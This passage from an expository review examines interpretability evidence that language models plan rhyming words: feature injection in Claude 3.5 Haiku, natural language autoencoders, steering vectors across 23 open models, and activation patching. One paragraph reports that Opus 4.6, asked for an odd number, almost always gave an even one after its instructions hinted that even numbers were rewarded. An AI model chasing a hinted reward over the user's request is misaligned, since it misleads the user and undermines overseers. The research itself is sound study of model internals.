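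One of the listed successes doesn't meet the stated criterion. When the researchers injected "rabbit" into a poem about rain, the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare." Either they counted near-synonyms as successes, in which case the 70% is not strictly a rate for the injected word, or they listed the line by mistake. A feature that only raised the probability of the token "rabbit" would not have produced "hare", so the injection seems to have supplied the idea of the animal and left the choice of word to the model.

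The lines vary a good deal in how well they lead up to their final words. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" is convincing because it uses "green" as a noun and the rest of the line leads up to it. A line about books whose stories make the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit" is also convincing, although at twelve words it is much longer than the seven-word line it replaced. Other lines hardly lead up to the word at all. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude continues "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would fit.

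Three of the four "green" lines end with "and green" after another adjective, and three of the four "rabbit" lines end in a comparison with "like a". These are stock phrases with a gap at the end, for an adjective in the first case and a noun in the second. The injected words fit those gaps, so the model may have prepared for the right kind of word. But a model that wrote "who tried to be helpful and" without any plan could still have added "green" because of the injection.

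To tell these cases apart, one could remove the last word from each altered line, give the rest to an unaltered model, and measure how likely it is to write "green". The probability might be high after "the meadow's verdant" and would surely be close to zero after "helpful and". Lindsey and colleagues don't report this measurement, so the 70% includes both lines the model built around the injected word and lines that merely end with it.

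## Can a planned rhyme be read and edited in plain words?

Lindsey and colleagues could find only the planned words that their transcoder had features for, and they had to work out what each feature stood for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that needs no dictionary of features. A language model describes a hidden state in ordinary English, and researchers can edit the description to change what the original model writes. The paper's first example is the carrot couplet again, but with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

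### From a hidden state to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the input is a hidden state and the code is a passage of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, describes the system as three copies of the same model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the hidden states. Training turns the other two into a verbalizer and a reconstructor.

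The verbalizer turns a hidden state into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the rescaled hidden state. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages, which together form the "explanation". It never receives the text that the target model was processing.

The reconstructor estimates the original hidden state from the explanation. It has only the layers up to the one the original hidden state came from. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned transformation converts its own hidden state at the last token into the estimate.

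If h is the original hidden state, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², the squared distance between the original and the estimate. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean hidden state. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the mean every time.

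The two parts train at the same time but learn differently. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each update moves its output closer to the true vector. The verbalizer samples its words, so the error can't pass back through them in the same way. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the explanations became garbled while the FVE went up. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries of text snippets, with the summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. This first stage alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the joint training that follows, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries. The finished autoencoders reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

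For the summaries, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words. The verbalizer therefore learned to write about likely continuations, whether or not the target model had worked them out, which matters for interpreting the couplet.

### The explanation at the line break

For the line break after "grab it", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print a five-passage explanation. It describes a playful verse about an animal and a carrot, and all five passages mention a rabbit. It also includes possible continuations of the poem, such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and "That silly habit". Most of these end in "rabbit" or "habit", the same two candidates that appeared in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A few mention the animal but don't rhyme, such as "Because that's what rabbits do".

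Much of the rest is wrong. The explanation quotes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contains neither. It also gives the word just before the line break as "rabbit", where the prompt has "grab it". Read literally, this would mean that the model has already seen the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for recurring themes instead of individual claims, so they interpret this one as suggesting a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit".

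The explanation alone is weak evidence for a plan. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can probably finish such a couplet itself. If the hidden state encoded only a rhyming poem, a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the verbalizer might still infer "rabbit". The researchers acknowledge that it could infer more than the hidden state contains. Probes have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a small classifier can infer far less than a full language model.

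### Turning "rabbit" into "mouse"

To test whether the described plan affects the poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and left the rest alone. The reconstructor converted both versions into hidden states, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

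The subtraction should remove most of what the two versions have in common, including the invented heading and the white jacket. The researchers then used Δ as a steering vector. They added it at the line break only, at the layer the autoencoder was trained on, about two-thirds of the way through the model:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the size of the change. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state.

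Without steering, Opus 4.6 wrote the same "starving rabbit" line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steered example is "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, because some partly broke down. One contained "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added in brackets that the humour was intended. The researchers also write that steering succeeds only about 50% of the time, but don't explain how that relates to the 80% figure.

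The experiment links the description to what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the vector may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" and "house", since both words are in the edited explanation. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the intervention overrode the rhyme scheme, as also happened with "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

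The edit also didn't require the model to change anything but the last word of the line, since a starving mouse makes as much sense as a starving rabbit. The model did replace "starving" with "ferocious", but "ferocious" doesn't fit "mouse" any better. A harder test would be to edit in a word that can't follow "like a starving" and see whether the model writes a different line to fit it.

Another experiment in the paper avoids the problem of promoted words. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but revealed in its background instructions that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token of those instructions and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect.

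The edit here named a consequence rather than an answer, so the method can do more than promote the words someone types in. It is less clear what the altered state represents. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions and a disposition toward certain answers would all respond to this steering in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe a comparison with a random vector for the couplet.

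The researchers also tried a more direct intervention on the couplet. They replaced the hidden state at the line break with the reconstruction of the "mouse" explanation, scaled to the original length, rather than adding a vector. This did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. Steering can magnify the difference between the two explanations by any amount, whereas a replacement gives "mouse" only the weight it has in the reconstruction. The plan in Opus 4.6 may therefore not depend much on this one hidden state. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

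Some evidence suggests that the layer was wrong. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism. This is arguably the more important result for the 2025 findings, because it confirms, without using any features, that the hidden state at the line break can determine the ending in the original model. The Opus 4.6 evidence extends the finding to a second model, but it is weaker.

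All of this evidence comes from the same company and the same poem. The couplet has been public since 2025, so the newer model, Opus 4.6, may have been trained on it, which would explain the identical unsteered line. If the model memorized the line, "rabbit" at the line break could reflect recall rather than choosing a rhyme. None of the continuations in the explanation contains "starving", which counts slightly against recall, though such details are unreliable. Repeating the experiment on newly written couplets would remove the doubt.

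### How reliable are the explanations?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text to measure how often its explanations are false. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted claims from the explanations and checked them against the text. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names or details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up by outside researchers, gives the paper's rates of true claims as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

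Most false claims were related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

The rabbit is closer to a theme than to a detail, so it is more credible than the white jacket. But these error rates cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. The claim that the model plans to write "rabbit" is about its internal processing, and the researchers have no error rate for such claims.

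A good reconstruction, or even a perfect one, doesn't show that the description is true either. Šekrst and Geld point out that an explanation only has to identify the hidden state for the reconstructor, and can do so while misdescribing what that state does. In the couplet, the word "rabbit" might lead the reconstructor to the right vector whether the vector represents the poem's subject or its planned ending. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's reconstructions are also far from perfect. Its FVE was 0.61, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, so it loses about two-fifths of the variation in the hidden states, more than the autoencoders for the two Haiku models.

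The outside researchers showed that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction even when its claims are mostly inaccurate. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and started one of them on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible descriptions of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces a much higher share of plausible claims, so these low rates may not apply to it.

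One possible reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each explanation. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, an independent look at the autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3 12B, found that removing the last paragraph, which describes the current token, damaged the reconstruction far more than removing both of the paragraphs before it. Whitespace and punctuation were also the hardest tokens to reconstruct, perhaps because they occur in so many different contexts. The line break in a couplet is one such token.

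*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a test that resembles the change from "rabbit" to "mouse". The test used one publicly released autoencoder to check which of two explanations gave a reconstruction closer to the original. The verbalizer's own explanation gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other hidden states. When compared with copies of itself in which one claim had been made false, it did so only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points and 50% expected by chance. The same check on the couplet would show whether the real hidden state is closer to the "rabbit" version than to the "mouse" version, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report this comparison.

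Training can reduce the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which used the open model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague. They also found that longer training could make explanations less informative while reconstruction still improved. In one test, the model had to answer maths problems without writing out any steps, and with more training the explanations mentioned a plausible solution method less often.

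### Autoencoders for open models

kitft's *NLA Models*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides the paper's trained pairs for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B (reading layer 20), Gemma 3 12B (layer 32), Gemma 3 27B (layer 41) and Llama 3.3 70B (layer 53). *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists an FVE of 0.752 on the training data for the Qwen pair. Training new pairs takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint phase alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

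Others have begun to train their own natural language autoencoders. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 78% at layer 42 of that model. ceselder warns against comparing FVE between models, because it depends on how much each model's hidden states vary.

Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, hosts *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an interactive demonstration that covers Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Visitors can read explanations for a poem in its ready-made "Planning Poetry" scenario, but the site reports no measurements. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced access for researchers' own programs, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour, which would be enough to read the line breaks of 120 couplets.

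Nobody seems to have published a couplet experiment with any of these open-model autoencoders. According to *Some observations about NLA explanations*, the open-model versions mostly describe surface properties of the text, and the published explanations from Claude models seem much better. An explanation from Gemma or Llama could therefore easily omit a rhyme word that the model had planned. Editing a rhyme word into the explanation and steering with the difference would be more informative than reading the explanations alone, and the released weights and code make that possible.

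## Can a simple steering vector change the rhyme in open-weight models?

The evidence so far comes from a handful of poems and from models whose weights only Anthropic has. In work presented at ICLR 2026, Maar and colleagues used steering vectors, a much simpler method, to look for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. The vectors changed the rhyme in all 23 models tested, but they were much better at changing the rhyme sound than at making a model choose one particular word.

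The researchers avoided transcoders mainly because of the cost. Training them for Gemma 2 2B would take an estimated 210 hours on one H100 chip. At that rate, all 23 models would take more than six months, and most of them are larger than Gemma 2 2B. The researchers asked for about $600 for computing on Manifund, a site where donors fund small research projects, and later reported spending $600 to $800. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who lightly supervised the project and co-wrote the paper, commented there that the work wouldn't be groundbreaking. But he thought it was worth confirming that very simple techniques can reproduce results found with very fancy ones.

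### Building the vector

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families and named them by their usual spelling: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

The researchers checked the 85 training lines by hand and replaced any that ended in the wrong sound. In some rhyme families, too many lines ended in the same word, so they started again with 17 different end words and five lines for each. If half the -ight lines ended in "night", their average would reflect that word as much as the rhyme. The researchers found that balanced lines made better vectors.

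They steered each of the ten families toward the next two in the order above, wrapping around at the end of the list, for a total of 20 pairs. For example, -ing was steered toward -air and -ip.

To build a vector, the researchers put "A rhyming couplet:" before each training line and ran the model on it. They recorded the hidden state at one layer and one position near the end of the line. For a change from -ing to -ight, the vector is

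s = m × (h̄_ight − h̄_ing)

where h̄_ight and h̄_ing are the average hidden states for the two families and m is 1.5. (The formula printed in the paper has sums where the text describes averages. With 85 lines per family, sums would make the vector 85 times too long.) To steer, they take a new first line that ends in -ing and replace its hidden state h with

h′ = h + s

at the same layer and position. Then the model writes the second line.

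The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of lines have in common, such as each being the first line of a couplet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average state is (4, 1, 2) for -ing and (1, 3, 2) for -ight. Subtracting the first from the second gives (−3, 2, 0), and multiplying by 1.5 gives (−4.5, 3, 0). Adding this vector to a new line's state of (5, 0, 7) gives (0.5, 3, 7). The third number, which might represent the subject of the poem, does not change.

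With m = 1, the vector would move the average -ing state exactly onto the average -ight state. Maar and colleagues found that this value often worked, but 1.5 or 2 worked more consistently. They suspect that the extra length makes up for errors in estimating the direction.

The researchers added the vector at only one token, so it could affect the end of the second line, several words later, only through attention. For each model and pair of families, they tried every layer and two positions, the cue word and the newline, and kept the combination with the largest effect, which means the published rates are the best of many settings.

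In tests on the Gemma 3 models, the strongest could be steered with a few examples or even a single pair of lines, far fewer than 85 lines per family. Extra training lines mostly helped the weaker models. This is surprising because the difference between two single lines reflects everything that distinguishes them, including their subjects. The result also weakens a complaint in *Where's the Plan?*, which treats steering only as a cross-check on activation patching because its steering vectors took 1,000 training prompts to compute.

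### How often does the rhyme change?

The 23 models have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They belong to four families: Google's Gemma 2, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama 3 (versions 3.1 and 3.2). Maar and colleagues tested each model in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests. They tested only the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 32B because it has no public base version.

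The paper's main example uses Gemma2 9B and the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, the model continued:

> Soaring above where true joy will sing

With a vector toward -ight, it wrote:

> Soaring above bathed in a golden light

The two lines diverge after their first two words. "Bathed in a golden" needs a noun, so "sing" could no longer follow. The model changed the line's grammar as well as its last word.

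The researchers also compared the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, for the first tokens of the two continuations at the point where the lines separate. Without steering, the score for "bathed" was 14.5 below the score for "where", or odds of about two million to one against it. With steering, it was 3.39 above, or about 30 to one in favour. The preference also reversed in three other couplets, though by less. The researchers chose these illustrations at points where steering had a large effect, and the change from -ing to -ight isn't among the 20 pairs in the main experiment.

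For the main experiment, Maar and colleagues sampled a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines. That gave 1,000 couplets per family without steering and 1,000 per pair with steering, for a total of 30,000 per model. A steered line counted as a success if its last word was on the target family's word list.

Without steering, larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions. With steering, most models hit the new rhyme about as often as they had hit the correct one before. The two clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already among the worst at rhyming and hit the new rhyme substantially less often than they had hit the correct one. The paper presents these rates as bar charts without printed percentages.

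The unsteered rate is the right baseline, because a model that often fails to rhyme with a real cue word is unlikely to do better with an artificial one. Against this baseline, steering with one vector at one token is almost as effective as changing the cue word.

Factors other than size also affect how well a model rhymes. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, which is eight times its size, and better than the base Llama and Qwen models. Maar and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger vocabulary may help. Of the rhyming words in their data, 72% are single tokens for Gemma 2 and 67% for Gemma 3, compared with 51% for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

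Tokenization might also explain the whole result in a less interesting way. If every -ight word ended in the same token, "ight", the vector might only be swapping one word fragment for another. The researchers argue against this because 51% of the rhyming words, a thin majority, are single tokens, and the others don't always share an ending. For example, Gemma 2's tokenizer divides "glare" into "g" and "lare", and no other rhyming word in that family ends in "lare". Their better evidence is that the rates hardly changed when they counted only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model.

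A steering vector can also change the rhyme when it is built from sparse autoencoder features instead of averaged hidden states. In one test on Gemma2 9B, the researchers took two features from a public sparse autoencoder, a dictionary trained to rebuild a model's hidden states. One feature was active on words that rhyme with "deep" and the other on words that rhyme with "night". They used the difference between the two features' decoder vectors to steer a couplet that began "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep". The model reached the -ight rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts, with lines such as "For burdens unseen, hidden from day's bright light". This vector wasn't computed from Claude's training lines, so a quirk in those lines can't explain the result.

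The researchers also steered with the weights of a probe trained to recognise rhyme families. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B produced endings such as "winter's core" and "a testament to yore". In one case the model went on to explain its couplet and wrote that "brick" and "fore" rhyme. The researchers had to tune the vector's strength each time for both the features (100) and the probe (400), so they used averages for the large comparison.

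*Where's the Plan?*, a later paper by other researchers, repeats the basic experiment with ten rhyme families, 100 training lines for each and the same strength of 1.5. Steering at the cue word redirected the rhyme in Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, but steering at the newline worked only in Gemma. The Llama model is more than twice the size of any model in the original study.

Jacopin repeated the experiment on three small models and reported a successful replication in Llama 3.2 3B, where the share of rhyming lines fell from 60% to 30%. This is weaker support because the drop shows that steering broke rhymes, which is much easier than producing a chosen new one. The drop also amounts to only six lines, which implies a sample of about 20. And Jacopin steered at a fixed layer, four-fifths of the way up the model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and usually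 found it lower down when steering at the cue word.

### Do the other words lead up to the new rhyme?

A model that improvises could also produce the new rhyme by retrieving the altered sound at the end of an ordinary line. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the rest of the line alone points to the rhyme.

Gemma2 9B wrote the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a first line ending in "brick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the same model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". Deleting the first line removes both the word to rhyme with and the steering, which acted on a token in that line. If the model still tends to write a word that rhymes with "brick", the earlier words in the second line must make that ending more likely.

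This is the measurement missing from Anthropic's experiment with "rabbit" and "green" in 25 poems.

The researchers define the regeneration rate as the share of shortened lines that the model completes with a word from the intended rhyme family. Some completions will belong to that family by chance, so they estimate the chance level by averaging how often the same lines end in each of the other families. A family with many common words, such as -ight, raises the score and the chance level equally, because it is the correct answer for its own lines and a wrong answer for the others.

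Without steering, all the models scored above chance. With steering, the target rhyme family came back about as often as the original family did in unsteered lines. In Gemma3 27B, the two rates were also close for individual families. Steered lines therefore lead up to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines lead up to theirs. These rates are much better evidence than a few striking examples, although some models' unsteered rates were not high.

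The subject of a poem could explain part of the unsteered result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and so is the next line, so "light" would be a likely ending even if the model hadn't planned a rhyme. The steered lines mostly avoid this problem, because the first line is still about something else, such as a bird's wing, when the model starts writing toward -ight. But the vector may also encode some of the subject, since even a balanced set of -ight lines probably mentions nights and lights more often than -ing lines do. Steering with a vector computed from unrhymed sentences on the same subjects would show how much this matters.

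The interpretation is in dispute, because Hanna and Ameisen base their doubts about backward planning in Qwen3 on a similar test.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether steering changed the model's predictions at each token of the second line. They gave the model the same text with and without the vector, then measured how often the most likely next token changed and how often the KL divergence between the two probability distributions was above 1. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

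In one line by Gemma3 27B, steered from an -ee rhyme to an -ight rhyme, the most likely word after "Now" changed from "it" to "all", while the overall probability distribution stayed similar. At a later comma, both the most likely word and the distribution changed. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more of these changes, but size had much less effect on where in the line the first change appeared.

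These measures show that the vector affects words before the rhyme, but not that the new words help the model reach it. The base versions of Gemma 2 had unusually high KL divergence without doing correspondingly well on the other measures. An early change isn't necessarily a better one either, since the model sometimes wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

### Steering the answer to a question

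Maar and colleagues then tried the method outside poetry. They chose ten nouns that begin with a vowel and ten that begin with a consonant, and paired them by kind, for example elephant with whale, eye with heart, and airport with hospital. As in the "accountant" example, the choice of "a" or "an" can show whether the model has already planned the noun.

For each noun, the researchers used 13 questions to compute the vector and five to test it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly. They also prepared seven neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which can be answered with either "elephant" or "whale".

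Steering from one noun toward the other reliably made the target noun more common. It worked quite well on neutral questions. On questions written for the original noun, models named the target far less often than when asked about it directly, probably because the other clues in the question still pointed to the original answer. In all 23 models, steering toward a noun that began with a consonant also made "a" more common and "an" rarer, and steering toward one that began with a vowel did the reverse.

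Maar and colleagues count this as backward planning, because the article comes before the noun. But every pair has one noun that starts with a vowel and one that starts with a consonant, so the vector also captures the difference between questions answered with "an" and questions answered with "a". A simpler explanation may be that the vector changes the article directly, and the noun changes only because "a elephant" is wrong.

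A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B addressed the same problem with verbs. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before giving the number. The researchers computed vectors between questions whose answer was 1 and questions whose answer was 3, with ten test questions for each.

When the true answer was 1, steering changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so it appears to have affected only the grammar. When the true answer was 3, the model wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On the keys question, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time.

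The researchers then put "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The wrong verb alone did not produce the wrong number, so where the number changed, the vector must have affected it in some other way. This supports planning, but the support is narrow because the keys question may account for almost the whole change in the verb. With ten test questions, a single question at 93% would raise the average to 9.3%.

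### Rhyme sounds and single words

Maar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models from 1 billion parameters upward. They describe the planning as weaker in the smallest models, so the claim there is that some planning exists, not that it works well. The claim also relies on their broad definition of forward planning, under which a stored rhyme sound counts even if the model hasn't chosen a word.

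Jacopin describes the steering method as shifting rhymes by family, without control over individual words. A vector toward -ight can still lead to "night", "light", "bright" or another word with that ending. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Anthropic found features for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit".

Maar and colleagues tried to control individual words and describe one of these experiments in an appendix. They steered Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B to end a line with either "night" or "light". The two words rhyme, so a vector that carried only the rhyme sound would not favour either.

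Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets for each word, with first lines that strongly suggested the intended ending. The researchers had the models complete each first line 500 times and kept only the lines for which at least 80% of the completions ended in the right word, which left a handful. They used these lines to compute a vector at the newline and tested it on "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", again with 500 completions per setting.

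Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Both effects were smaller than those from steering between families. From this and similar experiments, the researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger, and that single-word steering might work better in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

That is plausible, but two models and one published test line can't establish a trend. The effect could also be weaker because the word vectors came from a handful of lines instead of 85, though the strongest models needed very few lines to learn a rhyme family. And "night" and "light" appear in much the same poems, so the difference between their averages may be small and hard to estimate, whereas "night" and "kite" would have been easier to tell apart.

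## Which position in the text carries the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues steered each model at whichever position worked best, which in most models was the cue word, the last word of the first line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found an effect only at the newline. The difference matters because an effect at the cue word is much easier to explain without planning than one at the newline.

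### What an edit at each position can show

If a first line ends in "fright" and an experimenter replaces the hidden state of "fright" with that of "fear", the second line has a different word to rhyme with. Any model that rhymes well should now end the second line in a word like "appear", whether it plans or improvises. In the first few layers, the hidden state still represents little more than the word itself, so editing it there is almost the same as typing "fear" into the prompt.

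A line break has no sound, so if its hidden state contains information about the rhyme, attention must have brought that information from the first line. Suppose an experimenter changes only the state at the newline, to promote rhymes with "fear", and leaves "fright" as it was. The model can still attend to "fright" at any point in the second line. If it rhymes with "fear" anyway, it must be using the newline, which means it copied something about the rhyme there before starting the line and relies on that copy later.

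However, the copy at the newline may contain only the sound, which an improvising model could retrieve from there just as well as from the cue word. Copying alone therefore doesn't show planning. To show that the newline holds a planned word, an experiment has to distinguish between words that rhyme with each other, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "habit".

An edit at the newline that fails to change the rhyme doesn't rule out planning. By the middle layers, the hidden state of the cue word "fright" could represent candidates such as "night" and "light" as well as its own sound. Editing that state would then change the sound and the candidates together, so the result wouldn't show which one mattered. A model may also keep the same information at both positions, so that editing only one isn't enough to change the rhyme.

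### Fourteen models, two positions

Ma and Rui compare the two positions in *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), which distinguishes planning-compatible representations from causally active planning sites. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used linear probes, trained on 1,200 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the hidden state at one position and layer. In the middle and late layers, probes at the newline or just before it did substantially better than probes on the words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In ordinary text, by contrast, the probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from token frequency. The end of a couplet's first line therefore contains unusually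 good information about a word several tokens later.

In all three families, this information became clearer as models got larger. In Gemma 3, the gap in the newline's favour rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B. From the probes alone, one would conclude that large models generally hold a rhyme plan at the newline.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue word: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. The words in each pair have similar meanings but don't rhyme, so a change in the ending is more likely to come from the word's sound than its meaning. This is good design because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) emphasises, patching results depend heavily on how the two prompts differ.

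For the last pair, they copied the hidden states at one position from the prompt with "fear" into a run on the prompt with "fright", and the model finished the second line. The redirect rate is the share of lines that end in a rhyme for the other prompt's cue word. Each rate comes from 100 lines, 20 for each pair. These are the results when the researchers patched every layer at once:

| Model | Patch at the cue word | Patch at the newline |
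|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the newline changed the rhyme in two thirds of lines in Gemma 3 27B and in hardly any in the other 13 models. The probe and patching results differ most in the largest models. In Llama 3 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, probes detect the coming rhyme at the newline, but replacing everything at that position changed the rhyme in only 2% of lines.

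Patching the cue word redirected at least 37% of lines in every model except the two smallest Qwen models, which may rhyme too poorly for the test to work. In the larger Qwen models, the patch probably works about as well as a real change of cue word. Using different prompts, Hanna and Ameisen found that an unaltered Qwen3 14B rhymes correctly about 60% of the time, which is close to the 63% redirect rate here.

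The few successes at the newline in other models are probably chance. In Qwen3 0.6B, the newline patch scored 7% but the cue-word patch only 1%, and a model is unlikely to take its rhyme from the newline but not from the word it has to rhyme with. The confidence intervals for the newline in three Qwen models run from 3% to 14%, so they also exclude zero, although Ma and Rui write that only Gemma 3 27B's does. The rate at which an unpatched model produces the other rhyme by chance would be a better baseline than zero.

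### The second line has already begun

Ma and Rui's prompts contain the first line and the first three words of the second, such as "and hoped that" or "and then she", so the model writes only the rest of the second line.

The result for Gemma 3 27B is more convincing in one respect because three fixed words separate the patched newline from the text the model generates. The effect of the patch therefore has to reach the rest of the line through attention. When a prompt ends at the newline, a strong edit there may change only the next word, as Jacopin found in much smaller models.

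The fixed words also prevent the model from choosing a different opening to suit the new rhyme, and they may leave it little of the line to write. In the patched line "and hoped that someone would appear", the model wrote only two words before the rhyme. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether the model prepares for the rhyme, though it is still a good test of where the rhyme comes from.

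Ma and Rui also patched the three words themselves, but this never produced the other rhyme in any model. The models apparently don't pass the rhyme from one word of the line to the next, or at least not strongly enough to override the cue word and the newline.

### The shift around layer 30

When the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B are patched one at a time, a patch at the cue word redirects the rhyme in the early layers, while a patch at the newline does nothing. Around layer 30, the effect at the cue word drops sharply and the effect at the newline rises, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff. The newline effect peaks at layer 33, where patching that layer alone redirects 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%).

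Attention probably copies the rhyme from the cue word to the newline at about layer 30. Changing "fright" to "fear" at layer 10 therefore gives the newline the new sound, but at layer 40 the change comes too late because the newline already contains the old one. Patching the newline itself works at layer 40 but not at layer 10, because its state doesn't yet contain the rhyme at layer 10 and attention later brings in the sound of "fright".

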